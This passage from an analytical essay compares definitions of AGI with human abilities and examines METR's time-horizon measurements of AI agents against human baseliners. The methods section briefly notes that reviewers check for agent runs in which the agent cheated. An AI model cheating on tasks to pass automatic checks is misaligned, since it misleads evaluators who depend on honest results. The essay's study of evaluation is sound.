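The time limit affects the comparison because AI is usually much faster. *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, a forum post of AI forecasts, predicted that the best people would remain better, "though much slower", at writing novels and carrying out plans over several days. If an AI writes a decent market report in an hour and a skilled analyst writes a better one in a week, the AI wins when the deadline is one day, but the analyst wins when it is two weeks.

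Todd includes cost in the standard. For remote work, Todd considers the important milestone to be AI that does most economically important tasks at or below the price of a skilled person. This fits the hiring argument, since employers care about price as well as quality. But it makes the criterion depend on wages and computing costs, so the same system could meet it in Switzerland and fail it in India.

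## Should general AI have to pass tests that most people fail?

In 2023 Shane Legg wrote on X that AGI was probably not far off. By AGI he meant AI that does better than typical people on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He added that some critics now wanted a standard so high that most humans wouldn't meet it, and he took this as a sign of progress. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Legg was the one changing the standard. Marcus said that eighteen months earlier everyone in the field had assumed AGI meant more than beating ordinary people.

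Marcus used the example of a calculator. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but they expect a calculator to get the right answer every time. Nobody would buy one that was merely better at multiplying than the average person, or even the best person. He wrote that an AGI should likewise do what people ask, and recognize and decline what it can't do.

This is a demand for reliability rather than exceptional ability. Ordinary people could do most of what Marcus thought AI couldn't yet do, such as answer questions about a film they had just watched, summarise a text without inventing anything, or learn the rules of a game from a short explanation. Legg could have put any of these in his own test. The calculator standard is much higher, because no human meets it. It is also higher than Marcus's own earlier definition of AGI, which required reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human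 intelligence".

Legg defended his choice of bar in an interview on Google DeepMind's podcast, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He argued that if the bar were lower, an AI could count as AGI while failing at things we expect of people. He also pointed out that the typical person isn't going to be a Mozart or an Einstein. If the bar were much higher, AI would have to do things that many people can't, even though we believe that people have general intelligence.

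### Anything any human can do

Some definitions of AGI exclude most people by accident. A 2025 forum post that objects to such definitions gives the example of AI that can do anything a human can do on a computer. Different people can do different things, and this definition requires all of their abilities at once. Suppose one person can compose a symphony, another can prove new theorems and a third can interpret between Finnish and Korean. An AI would need all three skills to meet the definition, so none of the three people would qualify. Because the definition covers all eight billion people, it also requires everything the greatest living scientists can do on a computer.

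People present AGI as a human-level milestone, then say it is far away because current models are nowhere near a standard that almost no human meets. The post's author calls this an accidental sleight of hand. The author would use "baby AGI" for a system that solves new problems at a level well within the human range, "weak AGI" for average human reasoning, and "strong AGI" for everything the average person can do on a computer. By this scheme, baby AGI already existed in 2025. Strong AGI is close to Legg's minimal AGI.

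One commenter defended the higher standard by arguing that people have read for years that AGI might kill everyone, so they will assume that anything called AGI has the abilities those warnings described. The author replied that the warnings were mostly about superintelligence, which is the title of Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. Both have a point. Bostrom did use a separate word, but the AGI described in OpenAI's 2018 charter can also do far more than the average person.

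Another commenter preferred AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's view that the mark of AGI is being able to work out how to do unfamiliar things, rather than already being able to do many things. Marcus similarly defined generality as the ability to cope with new things. On this view, many tests that most people fail measure the wrong thing, since people often fail them because they never studied the subject. The post's author agreed but objected that Byrnes requires this ability at the level of a human genius.

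In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models are already AGI, because we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models meet the first two and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

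Philosophers replying in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* mostly objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible question, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. This is a good objection to relying on tests alone, but it isn't a reason to make them harder, because the table would pass harder tests too. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a related criticism, tracing the claim to functionalism, the theory that behaving like a mind is enough for being one.

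Kenny Easwaran raised a more basic problem. Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. The forum post's argument depends on the same assumption. If people aren't generally intelligent, as Goldfeder and colleagues suspect, a definition of general intelligence could exclude most people without being absurd.

Chen and colleagues start by defining general AI as a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". This definition also has the flaw described in the forum post. Chen says that no individual human can solve every problem, but if "a human" means humans in general, no individual can do almost all of those tasks either.

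### How few people are above average at everything

Even a modest threshold can exclude most people if they have to reach it on every ability. If the ten faculties in Google DeepMind's profile were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one in eleven would be.

The second figure comes from a model that can also handle other rules and thresholds. It gives each person eleven independent random numbers, *Z*₀ to *Z*₁₀, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The person's score on ability *i* is then:

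*X*ᵢ = (*Z*ᵢ − *Z*₀) / √2

Dividing by √2 keeps the standard deviation of each score at 1. All ten scores share *Z*₀, which contributes half the variance of each, so any two have a correlation of 0.5. A person with a low *Z*₀ does better at everything.

The median score on each ability is 0, so a person is above the median on ability *i* when *Z*ᵢ is greater than *Z*₀. They are above the median on all ten abilities only when *Z*₀ is the smallest of the eleven numbers. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so 1/11 of people, or 9%, pass.

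In the same model, about 45% of people (5/11) would pass a looser rule that required being above the median on at least six of the ten abilities, and 18% (2/11) would pass one that required at least nine. This is because *Z*₀ is equally likely to be in any position when the eleven numbers are put in order, so a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of abilities from zero to ten.

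The threshold matters as well:

| Threshold on each of ten abilities | Share who pass if abilities are unrelated | Share who pass if every correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 35% | 60% |
| 25th percentile | 6% | 31% |
| Median | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 600 |
| 99th percentile | nobody | about 1 in 100,000 |

In this model, half of all people have at least one ability below about the 14th percentile. The bottom two rows depend heavily on the bell-curve assumption, which is least reliable at the extremes.

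Adding abilities makes the rule even stricter. With *n* abilities and the same correlation, the fraction of people above the median on all of them is 1/(*n* + 1), or about one person in 1,000 for 1,000 abilities.

Most people would fail Legg's 2023 definition, which required AI to be better than typical on virtually all tasks. His later wording allows a lower pass mark, because it only requires AI to do what people can typically do. But in Google DeepMind's interview he described a test with perhaps thousands of tasks, in which failing one task means failing the test. Even if 95% of people reached the pass mark on each of 1,000 tasks, only about one person in five would reach it on all of them.

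If a test should be rejected because most people would fail it, Legg's test should be rejected too. We don't conclude that someone lacks general intelligence just because they can't read a map, since nobody requires people to pass every task. Legg requires this of AI because AI systems have gaps that would be surprising in a person.

### Prize-level work

Other criteria are demanding on purpose. In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agree in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality. They describe four of the tasks as ones we might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the best people can do.

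| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write a short biography without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write a persuasive legal brief without made-up cases; write a bug-free program of more than 10,000 lines from a plain description |
| The best people | Write a Pulitzer-level book; write an Oscar-level screenplay; make a Nobel-level discovery; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

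Even an AI that does all of the first six tasks must do at least two of the last four to win. Three of those four involve a prize, so it must produce at least one prize-level book, screenplay or discovery. The first reader to comment said prize-level work would go well beyond AGI and be close to superintelligence, and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal.

The bet is generous in other ways. Marcus and Brundage allow the AI to be adapted somewhat to each task, with a budget of about $1 million in computing and ten weeks of one person's work, but they rule out ten completely separate systems. They also leave out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

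Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *2025 in AI predictions* interprets this as a claim that AI could do work that takes a prize winner hours, days, or perhaps weeks. It warns against reading the prediction as a forecast of Nobel-level discoveries, which usually take years.

Legg added full AGI as a second level because an AI could do everything typical people do while we still lacked the methods needed for extraordinary work, such as developing a new theory in physics. A similar forecasting target, mentioned earlier, is a system that equals the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is easier to check because professionals do those tasks every day, whereas new theories of physics are very rare.

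### Deriving general relativity

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, sets the highest bar. He defines AGI as a system that can show "all the cognitive abilities humans can", according to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*. At a summit in India in February 2026, he proposed testing for AGI by training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying an AI that could do this would be AGI.

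Hassabis wants AGI to be both consistent and inventive. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he says that an AGI should perform robustly on all cognitive tasks, which Legg also requires. He also wants it to come up with its own conjectures instead of only proving existing ones. He says that current systems can play Go at the level of a world champion, but asks whether one could invent the game. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he doesn't think that solving an equation or a conjecture is enough, and wants a new Einstein, Picasso or Mozart.

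According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that the Einstein test is a test for superintelligence, since Einstein was an extreme exception among humans. Musk is right that almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it.

Hassabis could reply that he is testing a kind of mind, and that the human brain is a kind of mind that can produce general relativity. But testing that claim would take a different experiment. Suppose one physicist in 10,000 would have found the theory. An AI exactly as good as physicists in general would then fail a single attempt 99.99% of the time. A fair comparison would give the AI thousands of separate attempts, which is feasible because programs can be copied, and would need some way to tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

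*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, summarises a *Nature* report on several teams' attempts to build models trained only on historical texts. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and prompted it with observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, repeating the language of its sources without connecting the phenomena. Nick Levine and colleagues trained another model on texts up to 1930, but it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly because wrong dates and errors in digitised documents had let later material into the training data.

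These failures are weak evidence about the best AI, because the models tested are much smaller than leading ones. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists five historical models with between 340 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Leading models also train on far more text than survives in digital form from before 1911, so a historical model may fail for lack of data rather than lack of ability. Leading models can't take the test themselves because their training data already includes general relativity. The test can therefore evaluate a way of building AI, but not the AI that people use.

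The 1911 cut-off also leaves part of the answer in the training data. Einstein published the equivalence principle, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, in 1907.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks such starting assumptions are the hard part. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) separates three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction finds a rule in many observations, and abduction proposes a new explanation for something puzzling. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and nobody can deduce the premises of a theory, so he must have used abduction. Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly work out their consequences, but argues that language models can't come up with the assumptions themselves.

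The evidence since then is mixed. In July 2026, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that followed Newton's laws. The model didn't find the law of gravity but produced a different wrong law for each system, 张 reports. But two months earlier, an AI had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called that real conceptual progress because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it also drew on ideas already in the literature. That makes "can't" look too strong, at least in mathematics.

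### Hard tests as definitions

People use tests that most humans fail as a way to define general intelligence, to warn of large effects and to rank strong models. The objections differ for each purpose.

Legg's objection holds for a definition of general AI, because if ordinary people have general intelligence, it can't require something they are unable to do. Passing a hard test doesn't show that a system is general either. Some people have proposed testing AGI by whether it can turn a small sum into a million dollars. In Google DeepMind's interview, Legg said many people would struggle with that, while a trading program that could do nothing else might manage it.

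*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises the idea behind many such definitions, that minds can be placed on a single line with humans as the benchmark. Jagged profiles show that a system that beats the best humans at something hard can't be trusted with everything easier, though a single line would imply that it could. A hard test is still useful as one piece of evidence among many, which is how Chen and colleagues use olympiad results.

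### Hard tests as warnings

A test can serve as a warning about AI whether or not most people could pass it. If AI could make Nobel-level discoveries on demand, the effects on science would be enormous even if it couldn't follow a film. For this purpose, the commenter was right that everything interesting humanity does is something most humans can't do, which is a reason to watch for prize-level work even if nobody calls the AI general.

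AI could replace a large share of accountants, programmers and analysts without making a discovery as important as general relativity, so anyone who waited for such a discovery would be warned after many of the effects had started. A warning system needs several thresholds. The criterion for "powerful AI" is probably more useful for this purpose than Hassabis's test, because many jobs consist of tasks that take days or weeks.

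An AI can also pass a hard test without being general. It may solve one famous problem partly because a computer can check the answer, which lets the AI try many approaches and discard the failures. Most work outside mathematics can't be checked this way.

### Hard tests as rankings

Hard tests are useful for comparing models that all score well on easier ones. Humanity's Last Exam, a project led by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 2,500 questions on dozens of academic subjects from nearly 1,000 experts. One question requires translating an inscription in ancient Palmyrene script, and another requires knowing how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the exam was created because leading models scored above 90% on popular tests, so those tests no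 longer measured differences between them.

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model got it right, so the first scores were bound to be low. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1 in early 2025. These scores don't measure how far the models were behind people, because the organisers didn't remove the questions that people could answer.

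By January 2026 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 38.3%. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5%, on the 2,158 questions that don't need images. Mathematics makes up 41% of the full exam, so a mathematician who answered every mathematics question correctly and no others would score about 41%, less than Claude Fable 5.

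The exam's creators say that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on questions with definite, checkable answers, but would not alone suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently. Riemer and Peter go further, arguing that rising scores only mean that models have got better at the kinds of questions in the exam. AI has since settled open problems in mathematics, which seems inconsistent with this claim. They make a stronger case that the exam reveals little about which model is best for project management or customer service.

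The complaints about excluding ordinary people don't matter when the purpose is to rank models. A good ranking test only has to be one where the models get some questions right and others wrong. For this reason, an index of AI models dropped tests that had become too easy but kept Humanity's Last Exam, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes. A test can also be too hard to rank models well. The same index includes CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished physics problems, on which GPT-5.2 scored 11.6% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 9.1%, a difference of fewer than two problems.

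Small gaps are also unreliable on large tests. On 2,158 questions, a score of 55.5% has a margin of error of about two points. Claude Opus 5 was second with 54.9%, so the order of the top two could easily change with a different set of questions. Other objections to ranking models by this exam are that its questions are public and that companies can train for it. Both would raise scores without making the models better at anything else. A company that trained harder for the exam than its rivals would move up the ranking.

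## How do AI agents compare with professionals as tasks get longer?

Exam questions are separate tasks, but a professional may spend days or weeks on one piece of work. METR estimates AI agents' time horizons on longer work. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. Agents are typically several times faster when they succeed, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent works for two hours.

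### From working times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a financial trade simulator run 30 times faster.

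METR times its tasks by paying skilled professionals to do them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. In the first study, they made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours.

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If three people take 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 3 × 4.5, which is 3 hours. One very slow person raises a geometric mean less than they would raise an ordinary average. METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would increase task lengths by about 25%. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. It did so for 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it used before November 2026,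 according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

Each agent then attempts every task several times. A program marks the attempts as successes or failures, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, from August 2025, *h* is 137 minutes and *β* is about 0.57. A 16-hour task is 960 minutes long, so the right-hand side is 0.57 × log₂(137/960), or −1.6, and the predicted success rate is 17%. For a 25-minute task, the predicted rate is 80%.

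Agents are more consistent on individual tasks than the even chance of success that a 50% horizon suggests. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### The November 2026 update

In the first study, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Measuring where an agent starts to fail requires tasks that it fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR had already increased the number of tasks of eight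 hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite, and some open-ended tasks that test judgement, on which models are weaker.

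*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the original seven-month rate. The new figures fit the earlier ones, since a 12-hour horizon in February that kept doubling every 3.6 months would have reached about 46 hours in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

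But Faisal also reports that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. For those tasks, nobody has checked how long a professional would take or how many would finish. The true horizon is longer than a week if experts underestimate long projects, as people often do, and shorter if they overestimate them. The direction of the trend doesn't depend on this, because every model is measured against the same estimates.

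### How people score on the same measure

METR bases its human completion times only on successful attempts, which leaves out the many that failed. In the first study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on the two groups of longer tasks, which ran from one minute to 30 hours, and in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) on the very short tasks.

A logistic curve can describe both people's and agents' results. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits one to the baseliners' results and finds a 50% horizon of only 98 minutes. By that measure, GPT-5 was already ahead of the professionals in August 2025.

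METR distrusts the human figure because baseliners often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Some, for example, gave up on tasks to pursue bonuses on others, which doesn't show that the tasks they left were too hard for them.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with ordinary work, since professionals regularly finish projects that last months. One explanation is that they work under much better conditions than baseliners. They can ask colleagues, correct a misunderstanding halfway through and take an extra week if they need it. Another explanation, given in the post, is that METR's longer tasks may be intrinsically harder as well as longer. Most professionals could finish a month of routine programming, but a month-long task that continued METR's trend might be closer to proving a difficult theorem.

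### Comparing AI with people at each length

If people's own success rate falls as tasks get longer, a fixed 50% standard could be stricter than human level. The post therefore proposes a human-relative horizon, meaning the longest task on which an AI is still more reliable than the baseliners. To find it, the author takes the curves for people and for the AI and looks for the point where they cross:

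log₂ *t* = (*β*ₐ log₂ *h*ₐ − *β*ₚ log₂ *h*ₚ) / (*β*ₐ − *β*ₚ)

The subscript *a* stands for the AI and *p* for people. For people, the horizon is 98 minutes and the slope is 0.38. With GPT-5's figures for the AI, the curves cross at about 4.5 hours, nearly twice GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2.3 hours. Both succeed on about 36% of tasks of that length. GPT-5 does better on shorter tasks and people do better on longer ones, because people's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

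The table gives success rates calculated from the fitted curves. The last column is for one of the post's two hypothetical stronger groups, people who succeed on half of all 16-hour tasks.

| Task length | People, as measured | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | People, if half succeed at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 66% | 78% | 79% | 78% |
| 2 hours | 47% | 53% | 62% | 68% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% | 51% | 61% |
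| 16 hours | 22% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 7% | 3% | 11% | 30% |

The post puts the human success rate on a one-month task at about 3%, apparently counting a month as 30 days of 24 hours. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, which gives 7% on the same curve. Both figures are long extrapolations, since hardly any baseliner worked on a task for more than a day or so.

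The method's results depend heavily on the human curve. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, has a slope of 0.40 and people have a slope of 0.38, so the two curves are nearly parallel and cross only at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If people instead succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, the human slope falls to about 0.25 and Opus 4.5's horizon drops to 36 minutes. The author warns against taking the 444 billion figure literally and concludes that METR needs better human baselines.

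Both numbers come from the same AI results, so the difference between them comes entirely from assumptions about people. The 50% horizon avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how often people fail, but for the same reason it can't show whether AI is as reliable as people are.

### How the forecasts have held up

At the start of 2026, the post forecast when AI would be more reliable than people at every task length. It used a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date, because the human-relative horizon becomes infinite as soon as an AI's success rate falls no faster than people's as tasks get longer.

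| Human group | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| The baseliners as measured (22% at 16 hours) | 2 September 2026 |
| Hypothetical group with 50% at 16 hours | 28 December 2026 |
| Hypothetical group with 80% at 16 hours | 16 April 2027 |

For practical purposes, the earliest forecast came true sooner than predicted. Opus 4.5's results, which came out as the post was being finished, put it ahead of the measured baseliners at any task length that matters. The baseliners had weak incentives, so this standard is easy to beat.

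The December forecast looks partly right. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, it succeeds on more than half of 16-hour tasks and so beats the stronger group at that length. Whether it would do so at every length depends on its slope, which is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. With a slope of 0.5, typical of earlier models, it would stay ahead of that group up to about 100 hours. Against people who succeed on 80% of 16-hour tasks, it would stay ahead only up to about 4.4 hours. These calculations are rough because they mix human results from the old suite with an AI result from the new one.

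The post also extended METR's ordinary 50% trend, which then doubled every 6.8 months, and projected a one-month horizon in November 2030. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, that date is years too late. The author was right that progress would look faster when measured against people, but progress on METR's measure also sped up.

### Counting failed attempts

METR bases its task lengths only on people who succeeded, which probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose three people complete a task in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and a fourth gives up after nine. METR's figure would be 3 hours, the geometric mean of the three successful times. If the fourth person would have needed at least nine hours to finish, the geometric mean for all four would be at least 3.9 hours, or 32% longer.

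Survival analysis, a statistical method, treats a failed human attempt as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it. METR acknowledges that using this method would raise its estimates of task length. Higher estimates would also lengthen the time horizon of every agent that completes those tasks, so leaving out the failures makes AI look worse.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on LessWrong on 29 November, estimated that counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A horizon of 12 hours on METR's method would become 15 to 18 hours. This correction is probably too large if many people failed only because they had better-paid work to do, since such failures reveal little about the task.

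Treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Assuming that the baseliners as a group were slower or faster than the people METR meant to measure had a much larger effect. When this group-wide error was as big as the typical difference between individuals, it shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anything from 5 to 28 hours.

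The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. This is unsurprising, because an error that multiplies every task length by the same amount shifts all the models' horizons by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. Only an error that grew with task length could change the trend. Such an error could arise if stronger baseliners took on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test and has asked METR for the data to check. If stronger baseliners did, the estimated lengths of the hard tasks are too short compared with those of the easy ones, and horizons are growing faster than METR estimates.

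### Is a tenfold increase always the same size?

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but objected to rating their difficulty by how long people take. One task, writing a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, but it isn't necessarily about 24 times as hard for an AI as a one-hour task.

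METR justified using human time by showing that it predicts AI success fairly well. In the first study, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in average success rates. Nguyen and Fithian cite weaker results in other fields. When METR tried to repeat the analysis on video understanding, human time and AI success were only weakly correlated, and a 2026 study found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

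To check whether software tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

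Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did on all 12 measures they used. METR (2026) had guessed in March that letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time it takes humans was fairly unlikely to move horizons outside its confidence intervals, but it did for some older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The correction makes much less difference for recent models.

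Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without using human time, the points nearly matched METR's original chart after rescaling. So the chart seems to track a real ability even where its units are misleading.

But they warn that the link between time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for longer tasks. The November update extends the chart to such tasks, and most of their lengths are estimates. If 10-hour and 40-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI, advancing from one to the other was a smaller improvement than it looks.

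Another problem is that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long in 2025, when the best models had horizons in that range, and the tasks' topics were public. *How to game the METR plot* warned that, with so few tasks, a company could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. One commenter replied that the evidence for exponential growth doesn't come from those tasks alone, since the trend covers six years and also appears in other datasets.

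That reply supports the past trend better than any particular forecast based on it. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data. The curves matched it about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Newcomers and insiders

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the baseliners an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. They are not typical programmers. Nguyen and Fithian put the usual number of attempts per task at about four, so one unusually fast or slow person can change a task's measured length a lot.

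The bias doesn't clearly favor AI. Graduates of top universities are probably faster than average programmers, so measuring task length by average programmers' times would make the tasks count as longer and raise the AI time horizons.

METR's baseliners, the people it timed on the tasks, are unfamiliar with the work, which makes agents look better by comparison. Each task comes with everything needed to do it, but most real work depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. METR compares its baseliners to new hires or freelance contractors. Kwa and colleagues measured the difference on a small set of real changes to METR's own software, where contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

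If the same ratio held for longer work, a task that took a contractor 40 hours would take an insider 2 to 8 hours. The same agent's time horizon would then be a week when measured against a newcomer and less than a day when measured against an experienced employee. This difference is larger than any that ErnestScribbler's variations produced. Reports of time horizons should therefore state how well the comparison group knows the project, as well as the group's occupation and experience.

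### Reliability

A 50% success rate is low for most paid work. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons but grew at about the same rate. METR says that some work, especially where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot, is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

On GPT-5's curve, the 98% horizon would be just over a minute, compared with 137 minutes at 50%. METR doesn't report horizons for success rates that high because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, and a single broken task could change the result. METR also doesn't expect a doubled horizon to halve the need for people, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably make more complicated mistakes that take people longer to fix.

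The baseliners do worse by the same measure. Their fitted success rate is 98% for tasks of a few seconds and falls to 80% at about 8 minutes. The weak incentives probably explain much of this, but requiring 98% success on METR's tasks would still exclude the skilled people who provided the comparison. Employers get reliable work from people partly by letting them check, revise and ask for help, which one-off attempts under time pressure don't allow.

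A low success rate is less of a problem because agents are consistent. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's curve would predict if the runs were independent. An employer could therefore learn which tasks an agent can do and assign it those, though its success on a new kind of task would still be uncertain.

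### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. Witkin points out that they therefore require little judgement, never involve working with other people and seldom carry a penalty for mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task was novel or its environment kept changing. AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but it improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

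OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Progress was therefore fast on real work too, but these success rates are lower than METR's results would suggest. An agent with a 50% time horizon of about a week on METR's tasks would be expected to succeed on most tasks that take a few hours.

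Much of the gap could come from using different people's hours. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know the code and the project, a 50% horizon of about three hours falls within the range of 2 to 8 hours calculated above for insiders. In that case, the two measurements may describe roughly the same ability with different comparison groups.

The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is already adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Naam finds these figures 41 and 33 times shorter than horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. Naam thinks experts' familiarity with their own work could account for as much as a factor of ten, which would still leave a gap of three or four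 times.

Messiness is the most likely cause of the remaining gap. A researcher's request may leave out something that everyone on the team knows, or the agent may have to wait for a system that fails halfway through. But Naam's comparison also has a weakness, because its 33-fold and 41-fold gaps depend on time horizons inferred from a general index of AI ability, not measured on METR's tasks. The companies' own success rates are more direct evidence, and by that measure agents fail at more than half of the work that would take an OpenAI researcher between half a day and a day.

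## How do AI research tools compare with workers on reports and paid projects?

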